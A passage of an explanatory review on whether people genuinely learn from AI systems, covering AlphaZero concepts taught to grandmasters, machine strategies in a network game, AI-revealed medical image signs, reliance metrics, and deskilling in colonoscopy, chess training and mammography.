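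Schut and colleagues respond to the priming objection by arguing that players at this level routinely search for non-obvious ideas, so they are probably less susceptible to priming than weaker players. They add that they don't know how much priming affected the results. Their argument is partly convincing, since world champions already know that a quiet move or a sacrifice may be best. But a player can notice an unusual move and not trust it enough to play it. Repeatedly seeing AlphaZero choose such moves could increase that trust, even in a player who always looks for them.

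The researchers could have tested for priming without recruiting anyone else. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so each could also have solved puzzles on concepts that only the others studied, before and after the lessons. If players had improved as much on the others' concepts as on their own, priming would be the better explanation. A larger gain on their own concepts would have been evidence for concept learning. This test would have required more puzzles for each player, and the researchers were already trying not to overburden them.

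Priming could also have taught the players something useful. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player who learned to give less weight to material would have learned a broad principle, provided he also knew when material matters. Otherwise he would have learned only a bias towards strange moves, and would lose games in positions where the natural move is best. The final test contained no puzzles designed to distinguish the principle from the bias.

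### Do players miss the idea or the calculation?

jk_182 is also unsure how much the grandmasters learned, for a different reason. In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the blogger suggests that strong players often know an idea and notice it in the position, but overlook a critical move several steps later. If so, a grandmaster's wrong answer may reveal weaker calculation than AlphaZero's rather than a missing concept.

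The argument rests on one of the puzzles the grandmasters saw. A grandmaster chose Be3, which develops a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first plays Bg5, tempting Black to drive the bishop away by advancing a pawn to h6, then retreats to e3, so the bishop reaches the same square but Black's pawn has moved. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and the sacrifice leaves White better, but it loses if the pawn is still on its original square, h7.

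Every strong player knows that a bishop can be used to provoke a weakness, but to see why that matters here, a player has to foresee the queen sacrifice and judge the position that follows. jk_182's explanation therefore fits the grandmaster's mistake well.

Calculation explains the improvement less well, because looking through a dozen of AlphaZero's continuations is unlikely to make a world champion calculate better. The players may instead have examined moves they would previously have dismissed, either because of priming or because a concept showed them which moves were worth calculating.

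This puzzle would also make a good look-alike case. A researcher could show players the position just before the queen sacrifice, sometimes with Black's pawn on h6 and sometimes with it on h7. Players who had merely become fond of spectacular sacrifices would sacrifice the queen in both versions, while those who understood what the pawn does would do so only when it was on h6. Players could also solve both versions by calculation, so the researcher would need to limit their time or compare them with players who hadn't had the lessons.

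### Four puzzles and no stated theme

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays Qd2, a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that what this puzzle has in common with the bishop-move puzzle may not be obvious. They describe the concept as using tactical features of the position, including the opponent's weaknesses, to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by improving where White's pieces stand.

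The researchers also calculated how the concept relates to ones people already use, and found links to gaining space for White and to recapturing material. These links give a rough idea of what the concept is about, but a player couldn't use them to decide when to play Bg5 instead of Be3.

Some chess players were sceptical. In the forum discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, one reader could find no theme shared by the two puzzles and asked whether an idea nobody can put into words is really a concept. jk_182 replied that people would probably need to see more examples. Two puzzles are a small sample, and a grandmaster might be able to use an idea without being able to state it. But the grandmasters saw only four puzzles per concept, so the reader's difficulty is a reason for caution about what they could have learned.

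The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four. Schut and colleagues offer this as evidence that people can learn the concept, but it is weak evidence by itself. If the player could have solved just two of the eight puzzles without learning the concept, the random draw would still have put both in the final set about 21% of the time (6 in 28).

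### What counted as a correct answer

The grandmasters were scored on whether their moves matched AlphaZero's, so an almost equally strong move received no credit, and a matching move received full credit even if it was chosen for the wrong reason. Part of their improvement could therefore come from choosing the move AlphaZero prefers among several good ones.

A stronger scoring system would also measure how much each answer loses according to an independent engine such as Stockfish, and would require the next few moves of the plan. The players' written summaries of their thinking could also help. Schut and colleagues published some comments but withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so outside researchers can't rescore the test.

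The published comments show that the players respected the ideas and could follow them. They called moves "clever" and "something new", and one grandmaster explained that Qd2 stops an enemy knight move, protects a pawn and prepares the later sacrifice. But this grandmaster was explaining a line AlphaZero had supplied, so the comment doesn't show that the player could have found the plan alone. Another grandmaster called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot", which suggests a similar gap between following a plan and finding it.

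### Lasting effects and replications

The study reports no later retest and no test in competitive play, where players would get no hint that a position calls for an unusual plan and would have limited time to look for one. A grandmaster using one of the concepts in a tournament game months later would be much stronger evidence of learning.

The study also provides little evidence about far transfer. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* notes that the study used only standard chess positions. The network examined in that paper is rated about 2750 in standard chess but plays close to amateur level in Chess960, so what a network learns can depend heavily on the usual starting arrangement. AlphaZero is a different program, and nobody has reported testing whether its concepts apply in Chess960 or whether players who study them get better at Chess960.

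The lessons may have been too limited to show how much people can learn. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and could see only the continuations the researchers gave them. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own move against AlphaZero and see how it replies. A grandmaster who preferred Rxh5 could then find out why the attack fails, which might not be clear from the printed solution.

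No independent replication with grandmasters seems to have appeared by October 2026. AlphaZero's code and the games behind the study are proprietary, and Schut and colleagues couldn't share them, so outsiders can't repeat the extraction exactly. They could try the method on an open-source engine such as Leela. They can repeat the lessons more easily, because the prototypes are public. A new group of strong players could study some of the 13 concepts and then take tests on all of them. This would allow a comparison between studied and unstudied concepts, which the original experiment lacked.

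## Have people learned machine-found principles outside chess and Go?

AlphaZero's ideas are hard to teach under controlled conditions because nobody can state them precisely and few players are strong enough to learn them. Researchers outside chess have worked with simpler discoveries. One group invented a game whose best strategy can be stated in one sentence. Two medical groups found signs in photographs of eyes and skin with the help of neural networks, then taught people to look for them.

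### A strategy that begins with losses

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to play a game on small networks of points and links. The participants were not experts. They signed up through an online platform, and half finished within 14 minutes. The journal version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), gives the same main results.

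A player makes ten moves through a network of nodes, and each link between nodes adds or subtracts points. The player can see only the links that lead out of nodes they have reached. Someone who always takes the link with the most points can keep finding links worth 200. The links worth 400 are deeper in the network, behind at least three links that each subtract 50 points. The table shows the highest running totals for always taking the most points and for accepting the losses to reach the 400-point links.

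| After move | Always take the most points | Take three losses first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | −150 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,650 |

The better strategy stays behind until the seventh move, so a player who takes one loss and sees no benefit has little reason to take two more.

The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. For each link, the program learned a value *Q*, the total it could expect from taking that link and playing well afterwards. Training moved *Q* towards

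*r* + 0.99 × max *Q*′,

where *r* is the link's own points and max *Q*′ is the highest value among the links that follow. With invented figures, a link that costs 50 and leads to a position worth 1,000 gets a target of −50 + 990 = 940. A link that pays 200 and leads to a position worth 600 gets 200 + 594 = 794, so the program learns to accept the loss. It did no searching ahead, unlike a chess engine. Its advantage was practice, since it played 20,000 rounds in about five minutes while people in the first generation practised on six networks. It also began by grabbing immediate points and found the better strategy only later in training.

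Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were machines, and all the others were people. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. For each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's solution, repeated it, and then tried the network alone. They then solved four new networks without help, and these solutions became the demonstrations for the next generation.

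The final step is to test people without help on cases they did not see in training. In such a test, Marta's four memorised paths would not have helped her, and Dev would have had no demonstrator to follow.

### How well the strategy survived

Only someone who accepts the early losses can score above 2,000. Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one found this strategy and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 mixed populations, machines took part only in the first generation. At least one person in the next generation scored above 2,000 in all 15, and in nine of them at least one person did so in every later generation too.

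About 90% of the people who could choose a machine's demonstrations directly chose them. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had learned from someone whose chain of demonstrators led back to a machine.

People in the mixed populations averaged 309 more points per network than those in the human-only populations, with a standard error of 57. The advantage was 405 points in the generation that learned directly from the machines and 229 in the last generation, with a standard error of 82 for the latter, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Practice can't explain the advantage, because people in both kinds of population worked through the same number of networks and demonstrations.

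The players also wrote about how they approached the game, and three people coded these descriptions without knowing which population they came from. In each generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of players described deliberately accepting losses. Almost nobody in the human-only populations did, except in the one group where someone had found the strategy. The next generation never saw the descriptions, so learners had to work out the principle from four examples, much as the grandmasters had to with AlphaZero's puzzles.

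This is better evidence of concept learning than the chess study provides, because the researchers knew exactly what the principle was and could recognise it in the scores. But the nine successes depend on each generation's best player, so many players may not have used the strategy even in a population that kept it.

The test also included no similar-looking networks in which early losses weren't worth accepting. Brinkmann and colleagues discarded the roughly 9% of generated networks in which grabbing points beat a simple rule of always preferring losses. Those networks would have made a good test of whether players could recognise when to avoid early losses. Players did have to learn when to stop taking losses, since nobody can pass 2,000 points without taking at least four of the 400-point links.

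### Why an earlier experiment ended differently

Some of the same researchers had earlier seen a machine's contribution disappear within a few turns (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*). They arranged 177 people in chains of eight, with each person taking part in many chains. Each chain worked on a single network, which the players could see in full. A player watched the previous player's eight moves and then had 15 seconds to enter a path. In half of the 1,600 chains, an algorithm took the second turn.

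The researchers tuned this algorithm to play about as well as people do, but with the opposite weakness. They described both with a formula much like the one in the later experiment:

value of a move = its points + (1 − *γ*) × value of the best next move.

Here *γ* measures how heavily a player discounts what comes next. In a pilot study, *γ* was about 0.45 for people after a loss of 100 points and 0.20 after any other move. The algorithm used 0.05 after a loss of 100 points and 0.50 after any other move.

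Suppose, with invented figures, that one move loses 100 points and leads to a position worth 220, while another gains 20 points and leads to a position worth 80. The first move is better, with a total of 120 points against 100. A typical person values the first at −100 + 0.55 × 220 = 21 and the second at 20 + 0.80 × 80 = 84, and so chooses the second. The algorithm values them at 109 and 60, and so chooses the first.

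In half of the networks, avoiding losses lowered players' scores. On these, the player immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than would otherwise be expected, with a standard error of 8. The next player's advantage was about 13 points, which could be due to chance, and later players had none. People also copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solution than from a human solution with the same score. Nobody knew who had produced the solution, so distrust of machines can't explain this difference. People were also less willing to copy human solutions that contained large losses.

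The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different kinds of learning. In the 2022 experiment, a player could do better by copying a path they had just seen on the same network, without understanding it. Players also had little chance to find a principle, because only about one human turn in 15 came straight after the algorithm's, and the algorithm reused the previous person's solution whenever its own scored lower. In the later experiment, a player chose one successful demonstrator, saw four of its solutions and practised each of them.

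The number of learners also affects whether a strategy survives. Suppose that half of the people who see a strategy pick it up. In a chain with one person per generation, the strategy has a 0.5⁴, or 6%, chance of surviving four handovers. If eight learners all see it, the chance that none of them picks it up is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, per generation. The real populations were more likely than this to lose the strategy, because each learner could choose from only five of the eight previous players. Six of the 15 mixed populations lost it. But a group can keep a principle that most of its members fail to learn, provided later learners can tell who has learned it.

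### Conditions for lasting adoption

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will last among people if they are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can easily recognise its advantage. They place AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, among the systems whose discoveries people have not absorbed.

In pilot versions of the game, people found the simpler strategies without machines, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to learn. The researchers adjusted the game until the difficulty of its best strategy was between the two. None of the 195 people in the first generation found this strategy, but some people could learn it from four demonstrations.

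The researchers then varied the conditions in a computer simulation. Simulated players could use a random strategy worth 600 points on average, a greedy one worth 1,400 or the best one, worth 2,200. Machine players were 1,000 times as likely as human players to discover the best strategy. Adding machines let a population keep this strategy, which human players would rarely have found, when learners copied the highest scorer they could see, but made no lasting difference when they copied someone at random.

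The human experiment used one game, built to meet all three conditions, so it shows only that these conditions can be enough for people to adopt machine strategies. The press release describes the study more broadly, as showing the conditions under which people adopt such strategies. Brinkmann and colleagues tested what happens without the conditions only in the simulation, where the result follows partly from the rules they gave the simulated players.

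The conditions help explain why ideas from chess engines may spread slowly. A loss-first player beats a greedy one by as much as 650 points in a single round, which anyone can see on the scoreboard. A chess idea that helps slightly on a few moves has no such visible effect, so a player who adopts it may never find out that it works. An engine's win rates can show the small advantage, but a player who relies on them is partly trusting the engine's evaluation.

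### What ophthalmologists learned from a network

Doctors cannot normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye, but neural networks can. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used this task to test whether a network could lead people to signs that specialists had missed. The task has little medical use, but sex is recorded for most patients, so the researchers had labelled images.

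They trained a network on 3,306 images. They made heat maps of the areas that most influenced its answers, and altered images so that the network would rate them as more male or more female. From these they listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They measured all 14 in 100 new images and found nine differences that chance was unlikely to explain. They then measured those nine in another 400 images and confirmed five. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker.

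Next, they taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. The lesson took about 15 minutes, with a short presentation followed by 50 practice pairs in which people picked the male eye and then learned the correct answer. Before and after the lesson, everyone judged 100 pairs without feedback or help from the network.

| Group | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
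|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so neither group could do the task at first. Afterwards, both could do it moderately well, and the specialists had improved no more than the beginners.

Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. The article does not specify whether the final pairs were new, but the first test gave nobody the answers. Even if all 50 practice pairs had reappeared in the final test, a person would have had to remember about 32 of them, after seeing each once, and guess on every other pair to score 66%.

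It is harder to tell which signs people learned. In the 400 images, the five verified differences were small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. If a measurement follows a normal curve in both sexes, a person who could judge it perfectly would choose the male eye with probability

Φ(*d* / √2),

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the largest difference this gives 58%. Combining all five as if they were unrelated gives *d* = 0.55 and an accuracy of 65%. Several of them describe the same vessels, so the realistic limit is probably lower, yet people averaged 66% by eye.

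The test images may have shown larger differences than those 400 did. People may also have learned other cues from the practice pairs, since they received feedback on them. A control group that did the same practice without the presentation would have helped separate these explanations, but the study had none. The non-experts are not a control group, because they took the same lesson.

Delavari and colleagues note that people ended up about as accurate as the network, which they consider consistent with people having adopted everything the researchers had drawn from the network. The scores are comparable because the network's measure, 0.66 on one set of images and 0.73 on another, is the probability that it rates a random male eye as more male than a random female one. But people and a network can reach the same score in different ways. A network that other researchers trained on about 1.8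 million images reached 0.97, so the images contain far more information than anyone learned from this lesson.

The result suggests that the hard part was finding the signs. Delavari and colleagues compare it with an older study of telling the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that takes professionals years to learn. After researchers identified one distinguishing feature and explained it, beginners performed about as well as the professionals. The retinal signs would also meet the first two of Brinkmann's conditions, since specialists had looked at retinas for years without noticing the signs, yet could use them after 15 minutes.

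Researchers looked at the network's heat maps, made 14 guesses about which signs might matter, discarded nine and explained the other five to the learners, who never studied the network itself. This filtering makes the lesson more reliable than the network's own output, but the network may not rely on those five signs.

Later studies looked for signs in diseased eyes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the same group trained networks to tell sex from images of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina's blood vessels. They wanted to find out whether the disease looks different in men and women, which could matter for treatment. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Exploration of Clinically Significant Diabetic Retinal Neurodegeneration*, Yoshida, Murakami and colleagues used a network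 to look for signs of nerve damage in scans of 397 eyes, and retinal specialists then assessed 244 of the patients' other eyes themselves. Such a study can show whether specialists can see a sign, which has to be established before anyone tests teaching it.

### Looking at the skin around the lesion

The skin study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), began with actinic keratoses, patches that form on sun-damaged skin and can develop into cancer. Doctors often misdiagnose them, and the team had found in earlier work that mistakes about the pigmented form were one reason AI outperformed human experts. The team made heat maps of a network trained to distinguish seven kinds of pigmented lesion. The network relied more on the skin outside the lesion when it diagnosed actinic keratosis than when it made other diagnoses.

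A network that relies on the background may have learned something useless, such as a quirk of one clinic's photographs. But here the researchers had a medical explanation. Long exposure to the sun causes actinic keratoses, so the surrounding skin always shows damage, which isn't true of the other diseases. The researchers suspected that people focus on the lesion and miss this clue.

After medical students were taught to look for sun damage in the background, the share of pigmented actinic keratoses they diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. This result compares each of 189 students with their own earlier performance. MedUni Vienna's *Study illustrates huge potential of human-artificial intelligence collaboration in medicine* describes this as people using AI-generated concepts to improve their skills "independently of AI".

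The rise for this one disease could mean that students recognised it better or that they were readier to name it. Suppose hypothetically that they wrongly diagnosed actinic keratosis in 10% of other lesions before being taught and 20% afterwards. Their *d′* score, which combines correct diagnoses with false alarms, would then fall from 0.83 to 0.77, so they would be no better at distinguishing the disease. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, *d′* would have risen to 1.21. The most useful look-alikes for testing this would be other kinds of lesion on sun-damaged skin, because a student who had learned only "sun damage means actinic keratosis" would misdiagnose them.

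The phrase "AI-generated concepts" also overstates the network's contribution. Doctors already knew that sunlight causes the disease. The heat maps drew attention to a part of the image, and the researchers worked out what was there and why it mattered. The students learned a new use for a known fact, which is valuable for diagnosis but differs from learning an idea that no person had. They were also still in training, so their improvement doesn't show how much experienced dermatologists would gain.

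### Learning from language models

The game-playing program in Brinkmann's experiment learned from its own attempts, but language models learn mainly from human writing, so a principle that an expert learns from one may already be known to other people. Brinkmann and colleagues think that most AI systems now used in education and research pass on strategies that people already have. If a lawyer learns a principle from a chatbot and later applies it without help, she has acquired a concept, but it may have come from a textbook she hadn't read.

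To show that experts had learned something the model found, researchers would have to test them on new cases without the model's help, check that the principle was missing from the profession's literature, and compare the experts with colleagues who had spent the same time on the best human teaching material. The experiments mentioned earlier, with fraction problems and small board-game puzzles, removed a chat assistant before testing people, but those tasks have well-known solutions and need no professional expertise.

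Unlike the machine players in the reward game, a language model can explain its recommendations, and Brinkmann and colleagues expect explanations to make machine discoveries easier to learn. But the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so an expert could learn a sound principle from it that did not contribute to the model's success.

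## When does the gain come from relying on the AI?

Over hundreds of games, Dev has compared his own choices with his chess engine's. Where they differed, later play usually favoured the engine, so he now gives its choices more weight and his own less. He has learned how reliable the engine is, not how to play better chess. Trattner's formula for an assistant's estimated reliability describes this kind of learning.

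The result is real knowledge about the engine, and it can be detailed. Suppose, with invented figures, that Dev and the engine disagree in 100 positions and one of them is right each time. The engine is right in 72 of 80 open positions, but in only 8 of 20 blocked positions, where the pawns have locked together. Dev scores 80 if he always follows the engine and 20 if he never does. If he follows it only in open positions, he scores 72 + 12 = 84. To do this, he has to recognise blocked positions and remember the engine's record there, but he doesn't need to know the reason for any move.

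Whether Dev should follow the engine depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to spot, from random errors, which have no recognisable pattern. If all the errors are random, a person who wants the best results should always follow the AI when it does better than they do on average, and never when it does worse. The paper mentions a case from earlier research in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%. Most chess players are in roughly that position with a modern engine, so Dev is being sensible in following it.

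### Measuring reliance case by case

A match rate also counts the cases in which the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. They calculate two shares:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's correct answer / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

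relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both exclude cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. In an invented example, Dev chooses a move in 100 positions, sees the engine's move for each, and chooses again.

| Dev's first answer | Engine's advice | Positions | Dev's final answer is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
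| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

His relative AI reliance is 28/35, or 80%, and his relative self-reliance is 1/5, or 20%. The engine raises his score from 60 to 84, but he would have scored 90 by copying every move.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Dev would need a score of at least 91, which means 36 right answers in the 40 positions where only one of them was right. He gets 35 if he always follows the engine. To reach 36, he would have to reject one of its five errors and none of its 35 good recommendations, or two errors and at most one good recommendation. Good recommendations are seven times as common as bad ones here, so habitually second-guessing the engine can easily lose him more right answers than it gains. As the AI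 gets stronger, it becomes harder for an expert to improve on its score, and we can learn less about the expert from an assisted score.

High values on both measures don't show that someone has learned a concept, either. If Dev knows that the engine does badly in blocked positions, he can resist its errors there without understanding them.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. When the AI gave no explanations, people switched from a wrong answer to its correct advice 29.6% of the time, and kept a correct answer despite its wrong advice 71.9% of the time. They take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

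Together, though, the two figures suggest that people mostly stuck to their first answer, whatever the quality of the advice. There were only two possible answers, so people who kept a correct answer 71.9% of the time switched to a wrong one 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched from a wrong answer to the right one. This experiment shows why *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for separating how often people follow an AI from how well they tell its good advice from its bad.

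A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so the explanations may have helped them a little. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is less encouraging. In its experiment, explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed the AI was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

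### Doctors with the AI switched off

If Dev has let his own skills slip, he could play worse without his engine than he did before he bought it. The best evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths called polyps. Doctors particularly look for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. Hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

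In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software, counting only examinations done without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

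The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the review warns that seasonal variation, longer-term trends or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. The mix of patients matters because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

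*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp is. The inexperienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the experienced ones had done more than 1,000.

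| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' gain probably came from the AI's marks on the screen and not from getting better at spotting polyps themselves. After adjusting for differences between doctors, their odds of finding a polyp were 1.43 times the original odds while the AI was on, and 1.03 times after it was removed. Without that adjustment, they appear to have kept more than half of their gain, mostly because the three of the seven who had found the fewest polyps from the start did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. That phase was small, however, and the confidence interval for the 1.03 estimate (0.79 to 1.34) does not rule out a lasting gain.

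The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they had no gain from it to lose. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and doctors who pay little attention to an AI are unlikely to lose skill by depending on it. Their result also doesn't rule out a fall in detection close to the one in the Polish study. The odds ratio after AI was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end corresponds to a detection rate of about 23%, a fall of five percentage points.

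Both studies could be right because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations at the time, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. They also cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance while detection software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to mark polyps may search less thoroughly in the next examination without it, while knowing as well as ever what a polyp looks like. That habit could fade soon after the doctor stops using the software.

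A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection rates without AI held steady for three years after hospitals introduced the software. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster afterwards, and those who found few showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Their own trial has the same problem, because the inexperienced doctors took about two years to reach the last phase.

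### Learners who could ask for the answer

Experiments with learners are easier to control because researchers can randomly assign the kind of help each learner gets. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, 2025) reports the longest of these experiments, which took place in chess clubs. The 216 participants had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*).

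For 12 weeks they played training games against an engine set to their level. According to the researchers' page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the program alerted every player at important moments that the position contained a best move, without naming it. After the player moved, it either confirmed the choice or revealed the best move and explained it. One group, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

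Players with the button did better during the training games but improved by only 30% over the 12 weeks, compared with 64% for those without it. The difference remained in tests several weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth, although many said they knew it was bad for their learning. Stronger players overused it too. The button reduced learning less for more motivated players, but they still learned less with it than without it.

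One of the researchers reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with the button completed 24% fewer training games. If learning rose in proportion to the number of games, 24% fewer games would cut a gain of 64% to about 49%, so missed practice probably explains only part of the difference. The harm came mainly from help with positions that were difficult for the player but within reach. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference.

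Both groups learned with an AI, but the more successful group saw the engine's answers only after choosing their own move. The experiment is therefore evidence against getting the answer before trying, not against studying with engines. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the button left players worse off than ordinary training would have.

Shorter experiments found similar but smaller effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first experiment with fraction problems, people who had used an AI assistant solved 57% of the final problems without it, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. But the researchers had excluded everyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak solvers from the group without AI but kept those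 who had copied the AI's answers.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap was narrower than in the first experiment, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the group without AI solving 77%. The AI group no longer skipped significantly more problems. How people had used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the start, although their pretest scores were not significantly different.

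Li and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between assisted and unassisted play in Othello, a board game in which the player with more discs at the end wins. An assistant that had been given the best move helped 111 beginners with one puzzle, while another 100 worked on it alone. Those with the assistant finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for the others. On two related puzzles without help, the groups differed by only 0.25 discs, which chance could easily explain.

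Among the 97 assisted players who finished every puzzle, assisted and unassisted scores had a correlation of −0.307, so those who did well with the assistant tended to do slightly worse without it. Of the 29 players who won or drew the assisted puzzle, 11 scored in the better half without help, compared with 45 of the 68 who lost it. One player only asked where to move and then wrote "now?" four times. This player won with 33 discs but averaged 24 without help. Another player asked about general principles and never asked for a move. That player lost badly with 19 discs but averaged 36 without help.

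The assisted group did as well as the others once the assistant was gone, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that the assistant made people worse. More likely, asking for moves raised the assisted score but taught the player little. The share of messages that asked for a move correlated at +0.375 with the assisted score and −0.222 with the unassisted score. Thinking aloud barely correlated with the assisted score (−0.052) but correlated positively with the unassisted score (+0.358). Li and colleagues caution that people who think aloud may simply pay more attention to the board.

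AI help can also improve unassisted performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 students, in which access to an AI raised later unassisted scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The same overview reports that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without AI.

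The engineers were the only professionals among these learners, and they were new to the library. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how much skill a grandmaster would lose by relying on an engine. The experiments do show that a high score with AI assistance is poor evidence of learning and can even accompany less learning. A grandmaster who takes up an unfamiliar opening is in some ways a learner again, and might also learn less by checking the engine before choosing a move. But the effect may be smaller, because a grandmaster knows far more that could help make sense of the engine's move.

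### What experienced clinicians do with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, they showed a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

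| Radiologists | Correct grade when the advice was right | Correct grade when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When it contained a planted error, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But their accuracy was still 37 points lower than with correct advice, so expertise only partly protected them. The table compares final answers, so we can't tell how many radiologists would have been right without the advice or calculate their relative self-reliance.

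The radiologists had some reason to trust the system because they had just seen it give ten correct grades in a row, but it was wrong in 30% of the cases that followed. A good track record justifies deference only if the new cases are like the ones that produced the record, and someone who relies on the record alone may be unable to tell when they aren't.

### Verdicts that people remember

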